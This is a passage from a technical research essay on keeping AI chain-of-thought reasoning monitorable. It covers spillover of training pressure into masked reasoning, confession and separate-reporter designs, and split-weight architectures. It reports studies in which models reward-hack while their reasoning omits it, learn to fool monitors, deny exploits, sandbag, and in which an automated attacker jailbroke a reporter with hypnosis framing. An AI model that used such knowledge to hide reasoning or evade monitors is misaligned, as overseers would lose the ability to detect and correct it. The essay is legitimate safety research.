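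Confession training is a method of this kind, because its reward depends only on what the model writes. The second theorem assumes that training has no preference between an honest model and one that simulates the judge. Barak and colleagues reject that assumption, so the theorem doesn't refute their argument. They expect training to find honesty first, because telling the truth is easier than simulating a judge. The theorem shows that an accurate judge isn't enough to establish this. A developer needs another reason to think that training favours the honest model, and the relative ease of honesty is a plausible but largely untested one.

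Confessions can also include evidence for the judge to check, an advantage that the formal model leaves out. When a model identifies the line of code that fools a test, the judge can inspect that line and revise its verdict. This helps with facts the model can demonstrate, but much less with motives. In the sandbagging evaluation, a judge can verify that the answers were wrong, but it has no comparable way to verify why the model gave them. That could explain why the confessions reported the wrong answers but not the reason for them, although Barak and colleagues don't draw this connection.

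Rewards can also change what a model says without changing what it represents internally. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's activations to predict the answer to each of their logic puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing and no longer gave the right answer. Given one puzzle with each answer, the classifier would still have ranked the two correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, so their activations still distinguished the two cases.

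Such checks on belief are rare in research on lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute) shows that many models trained to lie for experiments don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret. Better judges may also be hard to train. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that in unfamiliar situations, detectors trained on real lies from open models barely beat prompted ones, and larger models with only a prompt often did better.

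### Shared weights and unasked questions

The same model writes both the answer and the confession, which Barak and colleagues consider an advantage over an outside monitor. Through attention, the model can draw on internal activations from its earlier work, including thoughts it never wrote down. The researchers don't yet know how much this helps. One test would be whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on those of other models.

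The mask also can't isolate the report from the answer, because the same weights produce both. Rewarding an admission may change later answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. Rewarding a deceptive answer may also make later reports more deceptive. The Anthropic group saw a similar effect with its tagged blocks, where lies carried over into text that training had only rewarded for honesty.

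Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to monitoring the chain of thought. The honesty reward puts direct pressure on the confession but not on the reasoning before the answer. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models write out less of their reasoning. But in OpenAI's first comparison, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, and did better only in some tests. Many of these tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which a model might not classify as misconduct and so might not confess.

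A chain of thought can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated. A confession follows a set form, and a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem the form doesn't cover. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) shows how much the question can matter, using GPT-5.6 Sol without confession training. Each test gave the model a log in which an agent had sent a database query and never received the results, followed by a question that only those results could answer. When asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs.

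Rocchia then had the model answer the question and attach a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. Of 100 records, 29 mentioned the missing results and the other 71 stated that nothing was unresolved. In a second run, 30 answers and their records mentioned the missing results, while the other 70 answers and their records left them out. A trained confession might do better, since this model wrote the record together with the answer and was not rewarded for honesty. Still, when asked in general terms, the model usually left out a problem it could identify when asked about it.

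Untrained reports may also be less complete when an agent has more to disclose. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied agents from 44 model versions on tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions. It estimates that agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict in about 83 per cent of their final reports, compared with about 51 per cent for agents that cheated.

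Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models trained to imitate teachers with hidden bad habits, along with a control model whose teacher had none. The control model still gave a detailed confession about maximizing engagement and collecting data. The confession matched none of the implanted habits, and its details came largely from the wording of the question.

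## How pressure reaches a masked span

A gradient mask removes the reward's direct effect on the reasoning tokens, but training can still change what the model writes there. Suppose a grader penalizes answers that mention a shortcut, but the developer wants the reasoning to keep mentioning it. The penalty can affect the reasoning in at least five ways.

| Route | How the penalty reaches the reasoning | What closes the route |
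|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The update to the answer changes weights that also write the reasoning | Separate weights for each span |
| Hidden states | The answer's gradient changes how the network processes the reasoning text | Separate weights, or stopping the gradient at the reasoning |
| Conditioning | The reward reinforces reasoning that leads to unpenalized answers | A mask on the reasoning, or a split reward |
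| Other loss terms | A KL or length penalty acts on the reasoning tokens | Extending the mask to those terms |
| Selection | Later fine-tuning imitates whole transcripts chosen for their answers | Masking the reasoning in the fine-tuning too |

A blind grader does not block any of these routes. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, calls the route through shared weights *parametric spillover* and the route through conditioning *conditional spillover*, using names from earlier work.

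### Shared weights

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ. The model chooses whether to include a certain word in its reasoning, then chooses again for its answer. Each time, it includes the word with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so the probability is 0.5. The grader subtracts 1 from the reward if the word appears in the answer, and the developer masks the reasoning.

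The average reward is −0.5, which serves as the baseline. The masked update then averages two equally likely cases:

- If the answer contains the word, the advantage is −0.5 and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5. Their product is −0.25.
- If the answer omits the word, the advantage is +0.5 and the gradient is −0.5. Their product is again −0.25.

One step at a learning rate of 4, chosen to be large for the example, moves θ from 0 to −1. The word's chance of appearing falls from 0.5 to σ(−1) = 0.27 in both the answer and the masked reasoning. A second step lowers both to 0.14.

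The mask doesn't change the average update here. The model makes its two choices independently, so the reasoning term, which the mask deletes, would have averaged zero anyway. If each span had its own parameter, the same step would leave the reasoning at 0.5.

A real network is somewhere between these two cases. With billions of weights and tags that mark each span, it could learn to avoid the word only in the answer. But the penalty doesn't reward keeping the word in the reasoning, and how far the change spreads depends on how the network represents the two spans. The nearly perpendicular gradients that Du and colleagues measured are little evidence that the reasoning would stay candid, because their reasoning objective didn't measure candour.

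Masked reasoning does change in practice. The overlap between masked thinking and answers fell by 35 per cent in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model, which they consider consistent with spillover through shared weights. Yan and Hewitt also list using one model for both spans as a possible cause of lost monitorability, separate from monitor pressure and accidental grading of the reasoning.

### Hidden states

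The answer's gradient also passes through the network's processing of the reasoning. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, and its attention layers let later positions use the results from earlier ones. When the software computes how a weight affects the answer, it adds up that weight's effects at all these positions:

answer's gradient = part from answer positions + part from reasoning positions

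Singh and colleagues explain the second part in EKLAV's appendix. Let z be the *hidden state* of a masked reasoning token, meaning the network's internal representation of that token at one layer. The mask removes the loss for predicting the token, but the answer tokens still attend to z, so the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to z can be nonzero. The update then changes the weights that produced z.

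The network uses a hidden state z in the reasoning both to predict the next reasoning token and as input to later positions. If training adjusts z so that the answer is less likely to mention a shortcut, the adjustment may also change how likely the model is to write about the shortcut in its next sentence of reasoning.

However, the gradient can't pass through the sampling of words. It changes how the network processes a given text, but carries no information about whether a different chain of thought would have received more reward. Singh and colleagues point out that the same path exists in ordinary distillation, and that its existence doesn't show that a model's answers depend on its reasoning. They derive the path but don't measure how much of the update flows through it.

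Training software could block the path by treating the reasoning's hidden states as constants when it computes the answer's gradient. That would remove the part of the gradient from reasoning positions, but the part from answer positions would still change the weights that reasoning and answer share. Schulz proposes a related but untested scheme in which a frozen copy of the model processes the text and the trained model attends to the copy's stored states instead of its own.

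Giving the reasoning and answer models separate weights blocks this route only if the answer model computes its own hidden states from the reasoning text. If it reuses the reasoning model's hidden states and the software lets gradients flow through them, the answer's reward can still change the reasoning model's weights.

### Conditioning

A second example shows what a mask does stop. Each span has its own parameters, so nothing passes through shared weights. The reasoning contains the word with probability σ(φ), and φ starts at 0. The answer contains the word with probability 0.9 if the reasoning does, and 0.1 otherwise. The grader again subtracts 1 when the answer contains the word.

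In the notation of the earlier sections, V(word) is −0.9, V(no word) is −0.1, and the baseline b is −0.5. The average gradient for the reasoning's parameter is:

0.5 × (−0.4) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (+0.4) × (−0.5) = −0.2

At a learning rate of 4, φ falls to −0.8 and the word's chance of appearing in the reasoning falls from 0.5 to 0.31. This happens even though the grader never read the reasoning, because the grader penalized the answers that tended to follow the word and the update applied that penalty to the reasoning too. Masking the reasoning makes the gradient on φ zero, so the chance stays at 0.5.

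With the mask on, the model can avoid the penalty only by changing how it answers. If the answer has a separate parameter for each case, one step lowers the two probabilities only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.88 and from 0.1 to 0.08. The overall chance of a penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.48, compared with 0.33 when the reasoning can change as well. Unmasked training therefore removes the word from the reasoning, because in this example that increases reward much faster. Masked training is slower, but it eventually gives the developer both an answer without the word and reasoning that still contains it.

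A split reward would also keep the penalty off the reasoning, while the task reward went on training it.

Neither method fully protects the reasoning of an agent that works over many turns. When the model reasons in a later turn, it has its earlier messages and tool calls in context. If training has removed a topic from those, the model may be less likely to mention it in its reasoning, even though the reasoning tokens received no gradient.

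### Loss terms outside the mask

A KL penalty left outside the mask, as in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' masked run, still trains the reasoning, but it can work against the other routes because it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Add one to the single-parameter example, on the reasoning word alone, with weight β. Training now comes to rest where the pull balances the penalty on the answer, at:

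θ = −1/β

The word's chance of appearing settles at 0.27 with β at 1, but falls below one in 10,000 with β at 0.1. In this example, the KL penalty protects the reasoning only if it is about as strong as the penalty on the answer. These numbers don't apply to real training, where the KL penalty adds up over thousands of tokens, but the same trade-off does. Extending the mask to the KL penalty removes one source of pressure on the masked span, but also removes a limit on spillover.

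According to Schulz, a KL penalty is also limited because it mainly discourages unusual wording. This may keep a model from drifting into a private language, but it does less to stop the model from giving ordinary wording a new meaning, and could even make that more likely.

Length penalties have no comparable benefit for monitoring. Schulz warns that a strong enough penalty could produce a shorthand that people can no longer follow. Counting only the answer's tokens toward the penalty, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did in their masked run, avoids the problem.

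### Choosing transcripts for later training

Later fine-tuning can also put pressure on a masked span. Developers often sample many transcripts, keep those with the best answers, and fine-tune a model on them. Unless the developer masks the reasoning here too, the model learns to imitate whatever reasoning came with those answers.

The effect can be large. In the conditioning example, half of all transcripts have the word in their reasoning. If the developer keeps only the transcripts without the word in the answer, those left are 5 per cent of the original set with the word in the reasoning and 45 per cent without it. A model that learns to imitate them will use the word in its reasoning about 10 per cent of the time, down from 50. A mask during reinforcement learning can't prevent this. The developer also has to mask the reasoning in the fine-tuning loss, which leaves only the routes through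 shared weights and hidden states.

Baker and colleagues recognized a similar risk in using a monitor to decide which training environments to repair, and Schulz extends it to the choice of training methods. Masking does not apply to these choices because they are made outside the gradient.

### Penalties on a visible summary

A 2026 study of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B tested whether a penalty on visible text changes the reasoning, and whether the change spreads to other tasks. The models wrote their reasoning, then a summary for the user. The researchers adapted four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with leaked information that pointed to a bad answer:

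- exam questions with incorrect scores from a grader,
- factual questions in which the user states a belief,
- a choice between two programs, where the faulty one passes a narrow set of tests, and
- decisions in which a morally corrupt option benefits the user.

The system prompt told the model to ignore the leaked information, but training rewarded the answer that information favoured. A language model also read one span of the output and penalized it for revealing the reward hacking. That span was the reasoning in some runs, which put direct pressure on the reasoning, and only the summary in others.

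In each run, the researchers trained the model on three of the four sets, mixed with 800 ordinary exam questions, then tested it on the fourth set and on medical questions in which a user holds a dangerous false belief. They held out each set in turn and used four training seeds.

Penalizing only the summary still made the reasoning less informative. As training went on, the models hacked more often, while a monitor reading their reasoning detected less of the hacking. The same pattern appeared on the held-out tasks, including the medical questions. A developer who checks the reasoning only on the training tasks could therefore miss damage elsewhere. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists this kind of spread from output supervision among the ways training can reduce monitorability.

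The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. The published curves are the clearest examples from the four runs, so they probably overstate the typical effect. When the researchers moved the leaked information out of its special tags and into ordinary prose, the larger model under direct pressure showed the effect clearly on only two of the four held-out sets. Both models are small and come from one family.

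The design doesn't separate the routes either. The runs used GRPO with no reported mask on the reasoning, so the pressure could have come through both shared weights and conditioning. The reward also included a term for the length of the reasoning. Masking the reasoning would show how much of the effect remains when conditioning is blocked. These tasks are also an easy case for spillover, because a model can pick the leaked answer without any reasoning.

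### Losing evidence without a penalty

Reasoning can become less informative even if no grader penalizes the model for mentioning anything. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models of 7 billion parameters on three tasks with flawed graders:

- **Python:** the model sees two tests and the grader runs only those, so code written just for them passes. A third, hidden test reveals the hack.
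- **Maths:** the grader accepts the correct answer or any negative number.
- **Lean:** the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checks only that the result compiles, so an empty statement can pass.

A separate 7-billion-parameter model read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the output was a hack. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with correct graders.

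| Task | Hacking rate, flawed grader | Monitor accuracy, flawed grader | Hacking rate, correct grader | Monitor accuracy, correct grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 95.7% | 92.5% | 7.0% | 92.1% |
| Maths | 99.1% | 31.9% | 2.6% | 90.2% |
| Lean | 85.1% | 16.0% | 7.2% | 78.7% |

The 90 and 32 per cent scores in maths aren't directly comparable, because the hacking rates are so different. A monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 97 per cent with the correct grader and 1 per cent with the flawed one. The share of hacks the monitor caught is a more useful measure. With the flawed graders, the figures imply that it caught roughly a third in maths, at most a fifth in Lean, and at least nine in ten in Python. So the monitor missed most of the hacks on two of the three tasks, even though nothing in the reward discouraged the models from describing them. A repeat of the Lean experiment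 with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a similar result.

The reasoning was clearly written but left out information. In all three flawed-grader runs, a language-model judge using a scale from 0 to 4 rated it 3.97 or higher for legibility, but between 0.8 and 2.1 for how completely it explained the answer.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation for their own results could apply here too. A model can write a negative number without planning to, so training can build the hack into the answer while the reasoning continues to discuss the problem. Masking the reasoning might not help, because the reward would then act directly only on the answer. Anwar and colleagues didn't test a mask, but they found that adding the monitor's verdict to the reward lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks, to 28 per cent in Python, 6 in maths and 1 in Lean. A later section covers their remedy, an extra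 reward for reasoning that helps predict the output.

These experiments made hacking easy for the models to discover. The maths prompt included a hint about negative answers, and the Python model was first trained on examples of hacked code. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a production model would find such a hack.

### Reasoning that a task requires

The usual reply to findings like these is that they come from tasks where the reasoning is optional. A model that has to work through a harmful task in writing to complete it can't easily leave that reasoning out. Schulz reports that Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning a model needs to reach its result from reasoning that may only rationalize a result it could reach anyway. They found that current models report their steps faithfully when the reasoning is needed.

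Schulz builds a two-part safety argument on this. A developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, then shows that a monitor would catch any reasoning that made one possible. The argument allows the model to think silently about harmless matters, provided that any dangerous plan has to appear in the text.

Several studies partly support the reply. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. Answers depended most on the reasoning in two sets of algebra and logic problems, possibly because the models did poorly on them without it. Across all the tasks, however, this dependence was not strongly correlated with how much reasoning improved accuracy. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserted errors and concluded that task difficulty affects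 the causal role of what the model writes.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether direct pressure could make a model distort written reasoning that it needs, using simple equations that a 3-billion-parameter model can't solve without written steps. They rewarded models for getting the right answer while convincing a monitor that the answer would be wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to fool the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100 to about 60 per cent because it had to do some of the steps internally and often got them wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model, which needed less of the written work, fooled the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy.

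This points to a weakness in the reply, since what a model needs to write down changes as models improve, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Models of similar ability can also differ in what they need to write down. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether removing a reasoning step changed a model's answer. On ordinary tasks, three of the four models mostly didn't need their steps. Even on artificial tasks with conflicting evidence, which drew out more real reasoning, removing a step changed those three models' answers only 28 to 35 per cent of the time. The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, depended on its steps at least 66 per cent of the time on every artificial task, including one-word reviews that hardly call for reasoning.

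Measuring whether a model needs its written reasoning is also difficult, and Schulz describes two possible errors. If a tester blocks the reasoning span, the model may reason in its answer instead, which makes it look more capable without reasoning than it is. The test may also underestimate what the model can do without written reasoning, either because the model deliberately underperforms or because the tester didn't let it use the extra computation that even meaningless filler tokens provide. Underestimating the model is more dangerous because it would lead a developer to trust a monitor that the model can bypass.

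Necessary reasoning may also omit the fact that a monitor is looking for. Anwar and colleagues make this precise with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z be the reasoning, O the output, X the prompt, and Y a property of the output such as whether it cheats. Then:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

- I(O; Z | X) is what the reasoning adds to the prompt as evidence about the output.
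- I(Y; Z | X) is what it adds as evidence about cheating.
- I(O; Z | Y, X) is what it adds about the rest of the output, once we know whether the model cheated.

If a task requires the reasoning, the left side is positive, but all of that information may be in the last term. Suppose a program must return one of two equally likely numbers, and the model also tampers with a test half the time. If the model works out the number in its reasoning, and the reasoning is unrelated to the tampering, then the reasoning carries one bit about the output and none about the cheating. The paper proves that a monitor's gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning is at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), with information measured in nats. In this example the bound is zero, so no monitor can gain accuracy by reading the reasoning.

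*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly points out that an answer can depend on reasoning that omits important information from the prompt. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) adds that training can distort the reasoning process itself. A model may then accurately report how it reached its answer and still persuade a monitor that a harmful answer is safe.

The reply is therefore strongest for harmful acts that need long, specific planning, where the plan and the misconduct are hard to separate. It is weak for a motive, a bias or a simple shortcut. It is limited even for long plans, because Schulz reports that Emmons and colleagues' models could evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it.

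The two toy examples show how the model's need for a word competes with a penalty. Suppose writing the word in the reasoning raises the expected task reward by g. In the conditioning example, without a mask, the gradient on the reasoning becomes 0.25 × (g − 0.8). The model keeps the word only if g exceeds 0.8, the amount the word adds to the expected penalty.

With shared weights, a mask can remove this protection. In the single-parameter example, the unmasked gradient is 0.25 × (g − 1). If g is 1, the two pressures cancel and the word's probability stays at 0.5. Masking the reasoning also removes the task reward's effect on those tokens, so the g term disappears. The gradient is −0.25 again, and one step lowers the word's probability to 0.27, however useful the word was. A split reward that withholds only the penalty from the reasoning would restore the balance, because the task reward could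 still reinforce the reasoning that the task requires.

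## Using separate weights for separate spans

If different weights produce the reasoning and the answer, a penalty on the answer can't affect the reasoning through shared weights. The most direct way to do this is to train two models, one that writes the chain of thought and one that reads it and writes what the user sees. An approach that needs fewer weights is to add a small set of them to one model and switch them on only for a particular span.

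### A reasoner and a writer

Daniel Kokotajlo's "Shoggoth+Face" proposal uses two models, a "shoggoth" that reasons and a "face" that talks to users. He thinks training bad thoughts out of a chain of thought only hides them. With two models, training can pressure only the face to look polite and compliant.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, adds another reason. In one of its endings, a company builds Safer-1, a model that thinks in English, and doesn't train its thoughts to look nice. A note to the story says this probably won't be enough once AI systems outdo people at AI research, and links to Shoggoth+Face as an example of a stronger technique. Safer-1 therefore also has paraphrasers, which reword its text to break up hidden messages, and on large tasks separate copies of it make, explain and execute the plans. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend this ending as a plan and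 describes its technical assumptions as optimistic.

Separate copies are not the same as separate weights. Three copies of one model can work without seeing each other's context, but if the developer rewards the explanations and updates the common model, the planner changes too. A real separation has two updates:

g_R = A_R · Σ ∇ log π_R(tokens of c)

g_W = A_W · Σ ∇ log π_W(tokens of o)

Here π_R and π_W are the probabilities that the reasoner and the writer assign to their own tokens, and each gradient has entries only for its own model's weights. The developer still has to choose A_R. As with split rewards, the reasoner can get the task reward without any penalty for the answer's style. Otherwise, that penalty would affect the reasoner through conditioning. If the reasoner gets no reward, its weights stay fixed.

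A comment under Kokotajlo's March 2025 post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* extends the idea to tasks with many steps. Before each step, the model would reason in private about how to win approval, then present the step to a grader. Each approval would count only towards its own step, so the model would gain nothing by setting up a later reward. A monitor could check the private reasoning for attempts to fool the grader. But the commenter has one model write both the private reasoning and the steps, so the two still share weights.

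Neither the scenario nor the discussion includes an experiment on the full proposal. Two 2026 studies have tested similar designs, one with a separate reporter and one with a separate reasoner.

### An honest reporter in an adapter

In confession training, the same weights write the answer and the report. *Split Personality Training* puts the reporter in an adapter that is off while the main model works. The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to each of the network's large weight matrices:

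layer output = W·x + s · P·Q·x

- x is the input to the layer.
- W is the original weight matrix, which training leaves alone.
- P and Q are two thin matrices, the only weights that training changes.
- s is 1 while the reporter writes and 0 while the main model works.

A matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, while P and Q of rank 16 have 128,000 in total. Setting s to 0 removes the correction, so the main model gives every token exactly the probability it gave before, which masking gradients does not guarantee.

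After the main model answers, the software switches on the adapter and inserts an instruction to review the answer. The reporter writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. The software then deletes the review from the conversation so that the main model can't read or respond to it in later turns.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. The reporter uses both W and its adapter, so any later training of the main model also changes the reporter. A developer who resumed reinforcement learning on the main model would have to retest the reporter and perhaps retrain it.

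The researchers trained the adapter by supervised fine-tuning on written reviews, with no honesty reward. Reviews that matched what the model had done were hard to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one likely to cause a particular fault. For example, a request to assess an essay might come with an instruction to be kind, which can lead to flattery. The model under study answered under one of the prompts. Claude then compared the answers to both prompts, which an outside reviewer couldn't do, and wrote the review in the first person. The filtered dataset had 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models of 12 to 80 billion parameters.

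The main test used an open replication of a model that Anthropic had built for practising audits. The replication is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, such as rewarding country populations in parentheses, and then to deny doing so. Half of the test answers exploited one of these flaws, and the rest exploited none.

| Reviewer | Adapter while reading the answer | Trained on reviews of | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed |
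|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audited model, no adapter | – | – | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | – | – | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Reporter | On | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Reporter | On | The audited model | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Reporter | Off | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Reporter | Off | The audited model | 96.6% | 78.0% |

The best reporters caught nearly every exploit in a model that otherwise disclosed none. When the researchers used examples from the audited model, they left out all four topics related to reward hacking, so the reporter had to generalize from other faults. Each row comes from a single training run and gives the result for the best of two to four review instructions.

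An ordinary Llama caught almost half of the exploits from the text alone, so the answers contained visible clues. The comparison didn't include an ordinary Llama with the same review training, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain required inside knowledge. The reviews are better evidence of such knowledge. Some named the invented flaw and the fictional study behind it, which the reporter trained on ordinary Llama's answers could have learned only from the audited model's weights. When asked about itself in an empty conversation, the reporter often listed several of its trained habits.

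In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to measure how much the reporter relies on surface cues. They trained Gemma-3-12B as a reporter on its own answers, then swapped the system prompts so that they no longer matched the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated this with Gemma trained and tested on answers from Qwen3-14B, where it had no intentions of its own to remember, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points to self-knowledge, which would make its influence about equal to that of surface cues. The estimate is rough because it assumes that surface cues are equally strong in both models' answers.

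On Qwen3-14B, the reporter was also more accurate than a linear classifier fitted to the model's activations. On topics left out of training, the reporter scored 90.6 per cent and the classifier scored 81.0 per cent.

Reporters did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless they had trained on that topic. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, so it has no hidden knowledge to report. Some reviews described an exploit accurately but argued it was legitimate and ended in PASS.

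Separate weights keep training pressure away from the reporter, but a user can still try to persuade it directly because it reads the same conversation as the main model. In 30 attacks aimed only at the main model, the reporter never failed. When an automated attacker targeted the reporter, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly by framing the conversation as hypnosis. Adding a sentence about noticing jailbreaks to the review instruction protected a Qwen reporter through 50 attempts but did not help a Gemma reporter.

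### A trained reasoner with a frozen partner

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had two models write one transcript. They wanted to improve large models with less compute by training only a small one, and they didn't test whether a monitor could use the reasoning. But their design is close to Kokotajlo's pair, and their results show what a reasoner learns when another model writes the answer.

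Training starts with two copies of a small model. One copy has a trainable adapter, and the other is frozen. The frozen copy opens the reasoning with up to 128 tokens, and then the two take turns adding up to 256 tokens each. The frozen copy writes the answer, which earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The masks are:

| Text | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Allspark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by the trained model | 1 | 1 |
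| Reasoning by the frozen partner | No such text | 0 |
| Final answer | 1 | 0 |
| Markers that the software inserts | 0 | 0 |

Masking the answer removes nothing from the trained model's correct gradient here, because a separate model with fixed weights writes the answer. The gradient has no term for that text, just as it has none for a search engine's reply. The two models also exchange only text, so no gradient can pass from the answer back through the trained model's hidden states. In outcome-masked GRPO, by contrast, the trained model writes the answer itself, so the mask removes a real term from its gradient.

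The reward still teaches the reasoner through the partner's response to what it writes. If z is a contribution and h is everything before it, its value is:

Q(h, z) = the average reward of the final answer, given h and z

Suppose the partner answers correctly 60 per cent of the time after the reasoner's average contribution, and 80 per cent of the time after one particular contribution. That contribution gets an average advantage of +0.2 before any scaling. It can get this advantage even if it is false or doesn't describe how the reasoner reached it. In one transcript that Liang and colleagues selected, the reasoner overstated what a passage said, and its partner switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

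The table gives accuracy on 128 maths questions and 128 logic questions, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

| Reasoner | Who writes the answer | Maths | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained 1.7B | 81.3% | 73.4% |
| None | 1.7B after ordinary training | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B after ordinary training | Untrained 1.7B | 88.2% | 71.8% |
| 1.7B after Allspark | Untrained 1.7B | 89.8% | 75.0% |
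| None | Untrained 4B | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained 1.7B | Untrained 4B | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| 1.7B after ordinary training | Untrained 4B | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| 1.7B after Allspark | Untrained 4B | 96.1% | 82.8% |

"Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same questions with one model writing everything. At equal size, the divided system matched ordinary training on maths and scored higher on logic, so freezing the weights that write the answer did not visibly reduce accuracy. But the standard errors reach about four points, each training method had one run, and the researchers had also used these questions to choose the Allspark checkpoint.

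The 4-billion-parameter results suggest that a developer can't simply pair models that were trained separately. A reasoner trained the ordinary way lowered the larger model's maths score by seven points, and the Allspark reasoner left it roughly unchanged. A strong writer can also solve many problems without help, so the other model's reasoning may reveal little about how the writer reached its answer.

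Liang and colleagues also trained Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model, alongside a frozen copy of itself. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the trained reasoner raised the best score of the much larger Inkling from 78.1 to 81.6 per cent. It also raised the scores of models from other companies, by 11.5 points for Kimi K2.6 and by 5.2 or 17.7 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra, depending on how long Nemotron was allowed to reason. Some of these last gains may come from the software, which made the pair answer when reasoning ran out but did not prompt a model working alone.

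The reasoner trained only with a copy of itself, so the two could in principle have developed a private code. But the reasoner's text also helped Kimi and Nemotron, other companies' models that would not have learned such a code. This is mildly reassuring about hidden messages, because the text must carry a good deal of ordinary meaning. The text could still omit information that a monitor needs.

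### Routing gradients inside one network

A developer can also reserve part of a single network for one kind of learning, and *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a general way to do this. The masks in earlier sections control which tokens contribute to the update, while gradient routing also controls which part of the network each contribution can change. The developer labels the data, for instance by token or by document, and assigns each label to a region of the network. During the backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the loss, masks block the gradient outside that region.

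For the policy-gradient formula, a simple version looks like this:

g_w = Σₜ αₜ,w · Aₜ · ∂ log π(yₜ | hₜ) / ∂w

- w is a single weight and g_w is its entry in the update.
- Aₜ is the advantage that applies to token t.
- αₜ,w is 1 if token t may change weight w, and 0 if it may not.

The original method applies its masks to connections in the computation as well as to individual weights, and allows mask values between 0 and 1. A standard operation can implement this in code by stopping the gradient at a chosen point while passing the activation forward unchanged. The masks therefore affect how the network learns without changing how it computes its output.

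For the same reason, routing alone doesn't keep a penalty on the answer from changing the reasoning. In the earlier example, the model includes a certain word with probability σ(θ). If θ is split into two weights, θ_R for reasoning and θ_W for the answer, the word appears in either span with probability σ(θ_R + θ_W). Both weights start at 0, so this probability starts at 0.5. The grader penalizes the word in the answer, and the developer routes that update to θ_W alone. One step at a learning rate of 4 leaves θ_R at 0 and moves θ_W to −1. If both weights are active throughout the transcript, the word's probability falls to 0.27 in both the reasoning and the answer. It stays at 0.5 in the reasoning only if the software also switches θ_W off there.

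The developer has to control both which weights the update changes and when those weights are active. *Split Personality Training* does both, because it trains only the adapter, which is never active when the main model runs. Li and colleagues also used separate adapters for tool calls and other text, but this didn't shield the reasoning, because both adapters learned from the same reward.

### What separate weights leave open

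Allspark's results show how much a trained reasoner can influence another model's answers through conditioning alone. The reward never updated the small model that wrote the answers, but that model scored 89.8 per cent on maths when paired with the trained reasoner and 81.3 per cent when it worked alone. If the grader had penalized answers that mention a shortcut, the reasoner could also have learned not to mention it.

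A length penalty can also put direct pressure on the reasoner's reasoning, even when a separate model writes the answer. In the second half of the Inkling-Small run, Liang and colleagues subtracted up to 0.30 from the reward when the two models' combined reasoning exceeded 5,000 tokens.

Using separate weights also can't undo earlier training. Suppose a company trains a chat model to sound harmless in everything it writes, then copies it to make a reasoner and a writer. In the single-parameter example, if that training moved θ to −1, both copies start with a 0.27 probability of producing the word. Separate weights prevent further spillover, but the reasoner keeps the tendency it inherited. The audited Llama shows how strong such a tendency can be, since its answers admitted none of its exploits until the adapter was trained to override its denials. A company could split the models before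 any training on appearance, but it would have to run more of the training process twice.

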